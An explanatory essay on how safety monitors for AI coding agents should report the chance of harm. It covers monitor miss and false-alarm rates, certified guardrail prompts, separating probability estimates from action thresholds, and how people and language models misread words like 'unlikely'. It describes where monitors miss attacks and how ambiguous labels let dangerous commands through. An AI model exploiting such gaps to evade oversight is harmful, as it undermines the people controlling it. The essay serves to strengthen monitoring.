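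More information did help the monitor catch attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the monitor more context, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. Across all attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks Anthropic had never seen, the monitor caught about half of those it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic didn't report how the added context affected false alarms.

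In the later test with 1,053 paid testers, the monitor blocked 800 commands that a tester approved. The testers blocked 6 of the 116 commands that got past the monitor, or about 5%. Asking a tired user to confirm whatever the monitor has allowed would therefore add very little protection.

Every command counted in that test was dangerous, so a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The real monitor's 89% has to be read together with the 0.4% false alarm rate, which came from other data and an earlier version of the monitor. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so some of that gap may come from differences in the users and their tasks.

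### Who applies the threshold

In auto mode, the monitor applies the threshold itself and gives the program only a verdict. The fast filter's caution comes from the wording of its instructions, so the team can't simply change a number from 1% to 2%. They have to reword the instructions and measure the error rates again.

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) shows how to cap the miss rate of a monitor like this by treating each prompt wording as a candidate threshold. The paper's simpler method generates 20 prompts and tests each on labelled attacks that weren't used to write them. It computes an upper confidence limit on each prompt's miss rate, discards the prompts whose limit exceeds the cap and, from the rest, picks the one that lets the most harmless cases through.

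When 20 candidate prompts are tested, a bad one is more likely to pass by luck, so each has to meet a stricter standard. Showing with 90% confidence that a prompt misses no more than 10% of attacks takes at least 22 test attacks if it is the only candidate and at least 51 if it is one of 20. Both minimums assume the prompt misses none of the test attacks.

In 4 of 12 settings, none of the 20 prompts passed. A second method, which rewrites prompts using restricted feedback from the certification data, found a passing prompt in all 12. Every certified prompt stayed under its cap on fresh test data. But a stricter cap could mean blocking many more harmless inputs. On documents with hidden instructions, GPT-4o-mini let through 86% of the harmless ones under a 30% cap on misses but only 58% under a 10% cap. The guarantee no longer holds if the attacks, the users or the underlying model change,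 and it doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the monitor.

A builder whose monitor can return a probability might also put how bad each kind of mistake is in the prompt, and ask for a probability and a decision together. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) tested this on code review in *When Policies Change Probabilities*. They took 360 software issues, each with one patch that had passed its tests and one that had failed, and asked four language models for the probability that a patch would fail. In one version of the prompt, both mistakes were equally bad and the threshold was 50%. In the other, accepting a bad patch was ten times as bad as rejecting a good one and the threshold was 9.1%.

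The costs don't affect whether a patch works, so the probabilities should have stayed the same, but they moved by an average of 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points, depending on the model. Some of this was ordinary variation between runs, but for three of the four models the change was clearly larger. In a controlled subset, three models gave lower average probabilities of failure when failure was more expensive, which makes a bad patch easier to accept. Mistral's model sometimes just repeated the threshold. When a warning card from a second model read "clear", Mistral's model gave exactly the printed threshold of 9.1% in 37 of 80 cases, and never did so in the matching cases without that number.

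Kudum and colleagues then calculated the losses at the 10:1 costs. Rejecting every patch loses 1 unit per issue:

| Model | Its own decision | Its probability from the same prompt, threshold applied in code | Its probability from the equal-cost prompt, threshold applied in code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.550 | 2.400 | 1.130 |
| Grok-4.3 | 1.365 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 2.480 | 2.440 | 1.010 |
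| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 3.740 | 3.530 | 1.080 |

Applying the threshold in code hardly helped while the high costs were still in the prompt. Most of the improvement came from using a probability that the model had given without the high costs in its prompt. The experiment doesn't show whether the costs or the printed threshold worsened the results, because the two always changed together.

The researchers also built a pipeline that separates estimating the probability of failure from choosing an action. A reviewer model receives the issue, the patch and the surrounding code, and outputs only a probability of failure. A separate monitor, Gemini 3.5 Flash, outputs its own estimate. Code combines the two using a formula fitted to labelled patches, then applies the penalties to choose an action. With equal penalties, the pipeline accepted 58% to 68% of the patches, and its loss per issue was 0.073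 units lower than that of the calibrated reviewer alone.

That gain comes more from the second model than from the separation. For three of the four reviewers, the monitor's probabilities alone were at least as accurate as the combined probabilities. When costs were equal, the single prompt that asked for everything at once did about as well as the pipeline for every reviewer except DeepSeek. So the evidence for keeping costs out of the prompt comes from cases where costs are unequal, as they nearly always are in safety monitoring.

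Code was also better than the model at combining evidence. In another test, the reviewers received a warning card with a stated reliability. If a card is right 80% of the time for good and bad patches alike, a warning should multiply the odds of failure by 0.8/0.2 = 4. In 11 of 12 comparisons, doing this multiplication in code gave more accurate probabilities than asking the model to revise its own estimate.

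Separating the judgment from the choice of action also makes faults easier to find. In *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (Sun, 2026), a small language model had to schedule meetings from incomplete requests. In one version, a single prompt had the model decide whether to ask a question or create the event. In the other, the model judged whether any details were missing, and a fixed rule chose the action. When all four details were missing, the single prompt succeeded in 10% of runs and the separated version in all runs. A different model sometimes failed in the separated version. Sun could see that the judgment and the rule were both right, but the model had asked the wrong question. Restricting the questions to the missing details raised success from 75% to 100% in the worst-affected group.

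A safety monitor's prompt should contain a description of the harmful event and a question about how likely it is, without mentioning thresholds, the action that will follow, or how bad each outcome would be. The receiving program should store a loss value for each outcome and use these values to compute the action. The team can then change a loss value without recalibrating the monitor.

Well-chosen thresholds and actions do not make up for a weak score. When Kudum and colleagues treated accepting a bad patch as ten times worse than rejecting a good one, their pipeline rejected every patch, whether it used the reviewer, the monitor or both. Half of the patches in the test were bad, so a good patch needed evidence of more than ten to one in its favour to bring its estimated probability of being bad below the 9.1% threshold, and the models never produced evidence that strong. The pipeline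 avoided the single prompt's heavy losses, but only by rejecting everything, which a program with no reviewer could also have done.

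## How people and language models read probability words

A receiving program can't compare "unlikely" with a threshold of 1% until a person or a model decides what number the word stands for. Intelligence agencies, climate scientists and doctors have long had this problem with their readers, and psychologists have measured what numbers those readers assign to such words. More recently, researchers have run similar tests on language models.

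### Kent's "serious possibility"

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies judged that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved the phrase, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official soon asked him what odds it meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had agreed to the same wording, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

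Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a chart to fix the vocabulary. They began with eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but decided that their evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions. Their next attempt began with the odds and had five phrases between certainty and impossibility:

| Phrase | Chance | Give or take |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
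| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

The chart has no phrase for a chance between 12% and 20%, or for one between 0% and 2%. Most of the commands a monitor screens fall into the lower gap, though it may not matter much for predicting wars. The program in the running example should allow commands below 1% and check those just above, but the chart has no words to distinguish them. Kent also didn't follow the chart exactly. He listed "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", which would make it 30%, but told readers it meant about 25%.

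Kent eventually gave up on an agreed vocabulary. Some colleagues laughed at his chart. Others, whom he called the "poets", thought words could convey only a general impression of the odds. Writers kept adding synonyms, and nobody could tell a director that a phrase he had just written in wasn't allowed. Someone building a monitor can enforce a vocabulary more easily, because a program can reject any label that isn't on its list. But this only guarantees that both sides use the same labels, not that they mean the same odds by them. The members of Kent's board had all agreed on a phrase while meaning different odds by it.

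Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers on 41 expressions of probability. Wark counted an expression as having a consensus meaning if at least 70% of the answers were within 10 percentage points of the most common one. "Probably" and "unlikely" met this standard, with 90% of analysts putting "probably" close to 75% and 80% putting "unlikely" close to 20%. "Possibly" and "serious possibility" did not meet it. The policy officers generally gave lower numbers than the analysts, so readers of the estimates tended to infer lower probabilities than the writers intended.

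### Stable averages, unstable readers

*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) combined 20 studies covering 52 expressions. Participants were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. The average probability they assigned to most expressions varied only modestly between studies, so Mosteller and Youtz suggested that the words could be given standard meanings. The exception was "possible", which meant distinctly different things to different people.

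They also found that words such as "very" roughly halve the distance to the end of the scale, so if "unlikely" means 20%, "very unlikely" means about 10%. If each repetition had the same effect, a monitor would have to write "very" five times before "unlikely" to get below 1%. Even the stronger words "impossible" and "never" averaged 1%, ten times the base rate of live traffic in the running example.

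Individuals can also disagree widely even when averages agree. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* describes an online quiz taken by more than 5,000 people. "Realistic possibility" produced the widest spread of numbers of any phrase in the quiz, although the UK officially defines it as 40% to 50%. More than half of the estimates were multiples of ten. We can learn from such coarse answers that "unlikely" is nearer 20% than 40%, but little about whether somebody would use it for 0.5% or 2%.

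### What happens when readers get the definitions

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research, publishes a numerical range for each of its probability phrases. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understand the phrases as the IPCC intends. In the study, 223 volunteers read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and estimated the probability each phrase was meant to convey. Some volunteers had no definitions, some could open the IPCC's table of ranges whenever they liked, and others saw a numerical range next to the phrase in every sentence.

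| Phrase | IPCC definition | Median reading, no range in the sentence | Median reading, range in the sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Estimates fell outside the IPCC's definitions 53% of the time when the sentence gave no range, and still did 41% of the time when it gave one. A quarter of the readers put "very likely" below 70%. The table helped only a little. Readers who could open it gave ranges that fitted the definitions 19% of the time, compared with 13% for readers without it.

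The results for the two low phrases probably look worse than they should. Budescu and colleagues reversed four sentences to get enough examples, and some became double negatives, such as one saying it is "unlikely" that there "has not been" significant warming. A reader who misses one of the negatives will give a number from the wrong end of the scale.

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran a similar test on 924 people, using statements from US intelligence reports. They asked each reader for a range and measured its overlap with the official one. For example, the official range for "very unlikely" is 5% to 20%. If a reader answers 1% to 15%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

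The average overlap was 32% when readers saw only the words and 66% when the official range followed in brackets. Putting the definitions behind a link or in a tooltip raised the overlap only to about 40%, partly because about half of those readers never looked at them. "Unlikely" had the lowest overlap of the four phrases tested. Readers also disagreed more about the negative phrases, with a standard deviation of about 21 points for "unlikely" and 13 for "likely".

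A developer who writes a rule for a monitor's labels is usually in the same position as the readers who had a link. The documentation defines "unlikely", but the developer may see no need to open it because the word's meaning seems obvious.

### How context changes a word

Even a reader with a settled idea of what "likely" means may read it differently from one sentence to the next. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986), in *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, asked professional weather forecasters to judge probability words in medical situations. They also gave students pairs of forecasts that matched except for how common the event was. "Possible" and stronger words meant a higher probability when the event was common. Words for low probabilities, such as "rarely", changed much less in meaning. The students' readings looked like some kind of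 average of the word's usual meaning and the event's base rate.

This kind of averaging can count the same evidence twice when a reader applies it to a monitor's output. Suppose that 2% of database migrations and 90% of clean-up commands are harmful, as in the earlier example, and that the monitor labels one of each "likely" harmful. In both cases "likely" stands for 70%, an estimate that already accounts for the type of command. A reader who gives equal weight to the word and the base rate gets 36% for the migration and 80% for the clean-up. The reader then treats the migration as fairly ordinary, even though the monitor had flagged it as unusually dangerous.

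The severity of an event also affects how people read probability words. Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, found that severity accounted for some of the effects that earlier researchers had attributed to base rates alone. Patt and Schrag (2003) describe one of the experiments in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*. People imagined a doctor using the same phrase, such as "slight chance", about warts, stomach ulcers and skin cancer, and estimated the probability the doctor had in mind for each.

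Serious events are often rare, which makes the effects of severity and base rate hard to separate. In *Communicating Environmental Risks*, Harris and Corner (2011) varied severity independently of the base rate and still found a systematic effect of severity in three studies. Weber and Hilton also found strong context effects that neither severity nor the base rate explained, so correcting for both would not give a word a fixed meaning.

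A reader who adjusts a probability word for severity can also count severity twice. For example, someone might read "slight chance" as 2% for a temporary file and 6% for a production database, then multiply that probability by the damage to decide what to do. The database's importance then raises both the probability and the damage.

A vaguely defined event can also change how people read a probability word. In Budescu and colleagues' test, readers gave "likely" a higher number in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a specific rise in sea level. The sentences differed in other ways too, but Budescu and colleagues suspect that readers were partly expressing doubt about what counted as extreme. "Harm is likely" has the same problem if the monitor's instructions don't define harm.

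Context also affects how people interpret numerical probabilities. In *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70% — right?*, Windschitl and Weber gave people experts' numerical forecasts and asked them to rate, on scales without numbers, how certain the events felt. The ratings still changed with the context. A person reading "3%" next to the name of a production database may therefore feel more or less alarmed than the number warrants, but the name doesn't affect code that compares 3% with a threshold.

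### Where ordinary code can go wrong

Ordinary code does not interpret probability words, so the context effects found in people don't arise when the program runs, but they can still affect the people who set it up. One person decides when the monitor should use "unlikely", and another decides what the program does on receiving it. These two people may understand the word differently, as Kent and the State Department official did, and may never find out because, unlike the official, neither asks what the other means.

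In the running example, no usual reading of "harm is unlikely" justifies allowing a command, although the phrase sounds like permission to go ahead in everyday English. Analysts in Wark's survey most often took "unlikely" to mean 20%. At 20%, allowing a command loses 20 units on average, compared with 4 for blocking it and 1 for a second check. Even if the monitor's developers used the word to mean 5%, allowing the command would lose 5 units on average. The rule's author therefore has to start from how often commands with that label are harmful, rather than from the everyday sense of the word.

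Reviewers who label commands for calibration also have to interpret probability words. For example, a policy might tell them to mark any command that "could" delete data the user needs. The analysts in Wark's study most often put "could" at 50%, but only 60% of them were within 10 points of that, too few for a consensus. One reviewer might therefore mark nearly every deletion while another marks only those that look like mistakes.

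### Language models as readers

Sometimes a language model reads the monitor's output, as OpenAI's security agent does when it looks up the Codex reviewer's decisions. How the model interprets probability words can depend on the rest of its input.

*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared how models and 123 surveyed people interpreted 17 probability expressions. GPT-4's readings differed significantly from the human ones on 12 of them. Its median was 10 points away from people's for "unlikely" and 15 for "likely", but identical for "almost certain" and "about even". The language of the prompt also affected its readings, and its median for "we doubt" changed by 40 points between English and Chinese. These models are now old, and each figure comes from only 15 contexts, but the language effect is worth checking in any monitor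 whose messages cross between languages.

In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) separated what a speaker believes from what the reader believes. They began with neutral statements, which a reader has no way of judging, such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets", and asked how probable Maria thinks it is. Ninety-four people and ten models gave numbers for 14 expressions. Each answer's score was the percentage of people who had chosen the same number. The highest possible score, from always choosing the most popular number, was 27.6%. The average person scored 17.6%. Seven of the ten models scored higher, including Gemini at 25.4%, so on neutral statements most of the models were closer to the typical human reading than the average person was.

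The models did worse when their own knowledge of a statement could influence their answers. Belem and colleagues switched to simple facts and falsehoods, such as a claim about the capital of Peru, and again asked only about the speaker's belief. For the same probability words, the six best models gave numbers that averaged 7.0 points lower when the statement was false than when it was true. People showed a much smaller difference. For "possible", the models' gap was 49.5 points. On 400 further statements from school science questions, nine of the ten models also gave lower numbers for false statements, by roughly 6 to 17 points.

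This could be a serious weakness in a safety system. The model that decides what to do about a command usually sees the command too and forms its own view of it. The monitor's warning is most useful when that view is wrong, but if the model has wrongly concluded that the command is safe, the effect would make it read the warning as weaker than the monitor meant. Belem and colleagues used trivia and human speakers, so the effect on monitors' messages could be much larger or smaller.

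*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models what number each of 11 expressions stands for, without attaching the expressions to a statement, which kept the models' beliefs about particular facts from affecting their answers. On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people do. They agreed almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference from people was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 and people at about 37. The human average is misleading because people tend to read "possible" as either near zero or near 50.

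Apart from the three fixed points, the models generally assigned higher probabilities to words than people do. The difference may be about 2 points larger for negative words such as "unlikely", but the evidence is weak. If a model uses "unlikely" for the same probability it assigns when reading the word, a person will tend to underestimate the danger being reported.

People and models also differ in how they relate opposites. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz found in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* that positive words are usually closer to 50% than their negative partners. If "likely" and "unlikely" mirrored each other exactly, their averages would add up to 100%. They add up to 85% in the human data that Petridis and colleagues used, and to about 96% for the models. If a developer sets "likely" at 70% and therefore "unlikely" at 30%, the second figure would be close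 to the models' usage but about 15 points above people's.

Asking the models to explain their answers made most of them more self-consistent, but increased the differences between models. It also caused some strange errors. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes put "impossible" at 50%, and at least once at 90%. In one case, gpt-oss-20b put "almost certain" at 1% because it had estimated how often the wording of the prompt would occur in ordinary text. A receiving program that made the same mistake with "harm is almost certain" could let the command through.

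### The round-trip test

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether a model can convert its own probability words back into the original numbers. They gave each model a number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase to describe it. In a separate query, they gave the model that phrase and asked for a number. If a model turned 15 into "unlikely" and "unlikely" into 22, the error was 7 points. They ran this test 150 times on each model.

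Some error is unavoidable, because a model uses only a limited set of values. If it has *k* values spread evenly over the scale, each covers a stretch of 100/*k* points, and the average distance from a random number in that stretch to its middle is a quarter of the width:

smallest possible average error = 25/*k*

GPT-5.4 returned 9 different values, so its lowest expected error was about 2.8 points. Its actual error was 5.0 points. A model that always answered 50 would be off by 25 points on average.

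| Model | Average round-trip error |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 points |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20.7 points |
| *Always answering 50* | *25 points* |
| Qwen-14B | 26.3 points |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 points |
| Mistral-7B | 27.0 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 points |

Four models did worse than a constant answer, but at least two of them were not answering at random. A model that spreads its answers across the scale can respond to the input and still have a larger error than one that always says 50, because its answers can miss by more. To test for chance, Petridis and colleagues shuffled each model's answers among its inputs 5,000 times and checked how often the shuffled error was as low as the real one. Qwen-14B and GPT-5.4 nano were clearly better than chance, and Llama 3 8B was borderline. Only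 Mistral-7B's results were compatible with chance under every version of the test.

Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family. This is a problem for monitoring, because builders often choose small models to reduce delay and computing costs. Even GPT-5.5's average error of 4.5 points is large compared with a threshold of 1%. That average covers the whole scale, however, and the error may be smaller near zero, where a monitor would need most of its precision.

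Each model in this test read only its own words. A monitor and the model that acts on its output are often different models, and any difference in how they use the words can add another error.

### Following one "unlikely" from monitor to action

Suppose a coding agent proposes to delete a database table called "orders_old". Among commands with similar evidence against them, 3% would destroy data the user wanted to keep. The monitor, a language model, writes that the command is "unlikely to be harmful". Another language model, the deciding model, reads this sentence along with the command and chooses an action.

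The meaning can first change when the monitor picks a word. On Kent's chart, 3% would be "almost certainly not", but a monitor could easily use "unlikely" for both 3% and 25%. It might also pick a different phrase for the same probability on the next run. When Petridis and colleagues repeated the same number five times, GPT-5.4 nearly always chose the same phrase, while Gemma 4 8B used about three different ones. Tang and colleagues found the opposite fault in GPT-4, which often kept the same phrase when the odds it was describing increased.

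The deciding model then has to interpret "harmful", which the monitor used to refer to lost data. If the deciding model interprets the word as referring to a malicious command, it may also rate harm as unlikely, without accounting for the possibility that the table might still be in use.

Next, the deciding model has to interpret "unlikely" as some degree of probability, even if it never states a number. The most common reading in Wark's survey was 20%. The model may also have its own view of the command. If it takes "old" in the table's name as a sign that nobody needs the table, and the average shift that Belem and colleagues measured applies, it will read "unlikely" as about 13%. The base rate may matter less, since Wallsten and colleagues found that it barely affects how words for low probabilities are read, at least in people. Both effects could have been much larger if the monitor had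 written "possible".

How much damage the misreading does depends on the available actions. With the running example's costs, the average losses are:

| How the deciding model treats "unlikely" | Action | Loss if the true chance is 3% | Loss if the true chance is 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As 13% or 20%, with a second check available | Check | 1 | 1 |
| As 13% or 20%, without a second check | Block | 4.85 | 4 |
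| As permission to go ahead | Allow | 3 | 20 |

When a second check is available, reading 3% as 20% does no harm, because both fall between 1% and 80%, the range in which the program should run the check. Without a check, the same misreading leads the model to block a command that it should have allowed, for an extra loss of 1.85 units. Treating "unlikely" as permission is more harmful. If a monitor used the word the way most of Wark's analysts did, the deciding model would allow commands that have a one-in-five chance of destroying something.

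The studies by Tang, Belem and Petridis and their colleagues mainly asked models to translate between words and probabilities, which is different from acting on a word. A model that translates "unlikely" as "20%" might still allow a command when the monitor uses that word. A builder can test this by giving the deciding model the same set of commands several times, changing only the monitor's phrase, and recording which actions change. Repeating the test with "3%" and "20%" in place of the phrase would show whether that model acts more consistently on numbers.

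The word can change again if the deciding model passes the warning on. In June 2024, Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two passages in which scientists called a claim "probable". ChatGPT accepted the claim that human activity is the main driver of climate change, and its headline said that scientists "conclude" it. ChatGPT rejected the claim that early vaccination increases the chance of autism, and its headline mentioned only a "possible link". If the deciding model summarised a monitor's warning in the same way, a security team could read that data loss was "possible" when the monitor had called it "probable".

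## Confidence levels compared with numbers

A writer and a reader may attach different odds to a free phrase such as "unlikely". A confidence level avoids this problem if it has a published numerical range, such as "low" for any probability below 10%, and if code assigns it from a calibrated probability. But it still gives the receiving program less information than the probability itself would. A level without a published range, such as the Codex reviewer's "high", is just as coarse and is also as ambiguous as a free phrase.

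### What a level leaves out

A program that receives the number can work out the level and act as it would have with the level alone, so it never has to do worse with the number. The statistician David Blackwell proved a far more general version of this in 1953. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) explains that one message is a *garbling* of another if someone could produce it from the other alone, perhaps with added random noise. A level computed from a number is therefore a garbling of that number. Blackwell's theorem states that one message is a garbling of an original exactly when every ideal decision-maker, whatever its options and preferences, does at least as well on average with the original.

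The theorem doesn't cover a level that the monitor chooses separately from the number. If a language model reads a command and writes both "high" and "70", the word may carry information that the number doesn't. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains that Blackwell's ordering ranks one message above another only if the first is more useful for all decisions, so many pairs have no ranking. The theorem also assumes that the decision-maker knows how often each message goes with harm and acts accordingly. A badly chosen threshold breaks this assumption and can make a program do better with a level than with a number.

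*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) shows that simplifying the input to a noisy channel can improve a particular decision, although garbling the output never can. Anthropic may therefore get better decisions by hiding the agent's commentary from its monitor, but rounding the monitor's answer afterwards cannot improve them.

We can calculate the loss in the running example, where a harmful command loses 100 units and a second check loses 1. Suppose the monitor rates 10,000 commands "low", which covers any chance of harm below 10%. Of these, 9,900 have a 0.1% chance of harm and 100 have an 8% chance.

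| What the program does | Average loss |
| --- | --- |
| Allows all 10,000 | 990 + 800 = 1,790 |
| Checks all 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Uses the numbers to check only the 100 riskier commands | 990 + 100 = 1,090 |

With only the level, the program does best to allow everything, and it loses 700 units more than it would with the numbers. A builder with calibrated probabilities can calculate this extra loss for any level that the program either allows or checks as a whole. It is the smaller of two sums:

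- Σ(100*p* − 1), over the commands in the level with *p* above 1%
- Σ(1 − 100*p*), over the commands in the level with *p* below 1%

Here the sums are 100 × 7 = 700 and 9,900 × 0.9 = 8,910. If all the commands in each level are on the same side of the 1% threshold, they call for the same action and one of the level's sums is zero, so a program does just as well with levels as with numbers.

In this example, moving the upper boundary of "low" from 10% to 1% makes the 100 riskier commands "medium", so the program checks them and the loss falls to 1,090 units.

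But suppose a second program uses the same monitor in a test environment, where a harmful command loses only 20 units. A check loses 1 unit, which is 5% of 20, so the program should allow commands with less than a 5% chance of harm. If it receives 500 commands with a 2% chance of harm and 500 with an 8% chance, the monitor labels them all "medium". Allowing them all loses 1,000 units on average, and so does checking them all. With the numbers, the program would allow the first 500 and check the rest, for an average loss of 700 units.

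Adding another boundary at 5% would help the second program without hurting the first. But each new threshold needs its own boundary, and even a single program can have many thresholds. The coding agent's threshold for allowing a command ranged from 0.02% for a production database to 25% for a temporary file. A company that sells a monitor to thousands of customers can't know all their thresholds, so it can't put the boundaries where they all need them.

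### What rounding did to forecasters

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when rounded to a few levels. They used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers in a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community between 2011 and 2015. The 380 questions included whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its level and compared the Brier scores before and after. With three equal levels, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%.

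The table gives the median increase in the Brier score across questions, so higher figures mean a greater loss of accuracy:

| Forecasters | Two levels | Three levels | Seven equal levels | Seven levels, narrower at both ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained individuals | 9.9% | 3.6% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Trained groups | 30.1% | 11.0% | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| Superforecasters (the top 2%) | 141.7% | 54.7% | 10.2% | 1.7% |

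Rounding worsened the best forecasters' scores by the largest percentage, partly because their scores were so close to zero that a small absolute change was a large percentage. If a superforecaster gives an event a 98% chance and it happens, the Brier score for that forecast is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 83.3% raises the score to 0.028, about 70 times as much. Still, the rounding discarded real information. Likewise, if a builder improves a monitor but keeps sending only three confidence levels, much of the improvement may never reach the receiving program.

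The position of the boundaries mattered as well as their number. The last two columns both have seven levels, but the scale in the last one, which US intelligence agencies now use, has separate levels for chances of 5% or less and 95% or more. That cut the superforecasters' median loss from 10.2% to 1.7%. Friedman and colleagues also looked at each part of the equal scale separately, and found that rounding worsened the superforecasters' median score by 32% for forecasts below 15%, but by 1% for forecasts near 50%.

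Monitors need most of their precision near zero, because most commands are harmless. Even 20 equal levels would group together everything below 5%, including nearly all the live commands in the running example. *Precision of Sets of Forecasts* criticises equal levels because a scale with steps of 5 points makes 96% and 99.99999% as similar as 51% and 54.99999%, although 99.99999% expresses far more certainty than 96%. It recommends measuring precision in log-odds, the *z* used earlier for calibration. On that scale, 0.1% and 8% are about as far apart as 50% and 99%.

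If a monitor has to send levels, each boundary should therefore be several times the one before, for example 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. If programs block above 80%, that should be a boundary too. These five boundaries create six levels, which would separate the two groups in the worked example.

The study is limited as evidence about words. The volunteers forecast in numbers, and the researchers rounded these to simulate the effect of using levels. They also assumed that readers would take each level to mean its midpoint, which is optimistic given how people read probability words, so the losses with real readers could easily be larger.

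### How certain a phone alert has to be

Emergency services have used levels with defined meanings for years, and automated systems act on them. *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2*, from the standards body OASIS, defines a standard format for sending one warning to sirens, phones, broadcasters and road signs. The format is designed for machines to send as well as receive. In one design scenario, sensors along a beach exchange messages in this format, and tsunami sirens go off when the sensors' combined readings indicate an immediate threat.

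Each description of an event must include a certainty, a severity and an urgency, in separate fields. Certainty has five values:

| Value | Defined meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Observed | The event has happened or is happening |
| Likely | Probability above about 50% |
| Possible | Probability of about 50% or less |
| Unlikely | Probability near zero |
| Unknown | Certainty not known |

This avoids several faults of the commercial monitors. A program can't mistake severity for probability, and a sender with no estimate can choose "Unknown" instead of a low value that looks reassuring.

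The certainty field also affects whether phones in the United States receive an alert. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), an alert about an imminent threat must have a certainty of "Observed" or "Likely", a severity of "Extreme" or "Severe", and an urgency that calls for action within about an hour. The later text on FindLaw has the same requirement, and FEMA, the federal emergency agency, teaches it to the officials who send alerts.

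A flood with a 55% chance of killing people can therefore qualify, but one with a 45% chance cannot, however many people it threatens. Requiring more than 50% may be reasonable for phone alerts, since needless alerts could teach people to ignore them. But a regulator who wanted to require only 20% for the most extreme threats couldn't do so with these levels, because "Possible" covers everything from just above zero to about 50%, and accepting it would also let in very improbable events.

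With three separate minimums, greater severity also can't make up for lower certainty. A similar rule for the coding agent would allow the database migrations described earlier, which had a 2% chance of losing 5,000 units. Google Cloud's default rule has the opposite fault, because it blocks whenever either field has a high value.

Even published boundaries can differ between documents. *CAP Alert Elements*, a training sheet from the World Meteorological Organization, classifies exactly 50% as "Likely", while OASIS classifies it as "Possible". This difference matters because people often choose round numbers. In the forecasting tournament, 49% of all forecasts were multiples of ten. A forecast of 50% could trigger a phone alert under one document but not the other.

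### Translating between scales

Security companies have a related standard for exchanging information about threats, such as malicious internet addresses. OASIS's *STIX v2.1* (2025) lets the sender attach a confidence from 0 to 100, and treats a missing value as unspecified, not as zero. It has tables that convert the number to and from several scales of words. Any tool that displays the confidence on one of those scales must use that scale's table.

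In Kelley, in *STIX Confidence proposal nearing completion*, the plan was for one number to sit underneath all the word scales, so that each tool could keep its own. This works as long as every tool also keeps the number. EclecticIQ's *STIX 2.1 Observed Data SDO* describes a product that converts the number to none, low, medium or high on arrival. It keeps the original only in a copy of the incoming record. If a tool like this shared the information again using only its own level, the tables would change the meaning:

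| Original phrase | Number sent | Level in the second tool | Number if the tool resends the level | Phrase on the original scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unlikely | 30 | Medium | 50 | Even chance |
| Likely | 70 | High | 85 | Highly likely |
| Highly unlikely | 10 | Low | 15 | Highly unlikely |

Every tool here follows the standard correctly, but "unlikely" still becomes "even chance" because the ranges on the two scales overlap without matching. "Unlikely" covers 20 to 39, which straddles the boundary between "low" and "medium" at 30.

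Some scales also attach a meaning that the number doesn't have. If a sender chooses "high", the value becomes 85. A tool using the Admiralty scale, a system for grading intelligence, must then show it as "Confirmed by other sources", even if nobody else has looked at the information. A participant in the drafting discussion at OASIS (2016) predicted this problem and warned that "low" in one tool could become "none" in another.

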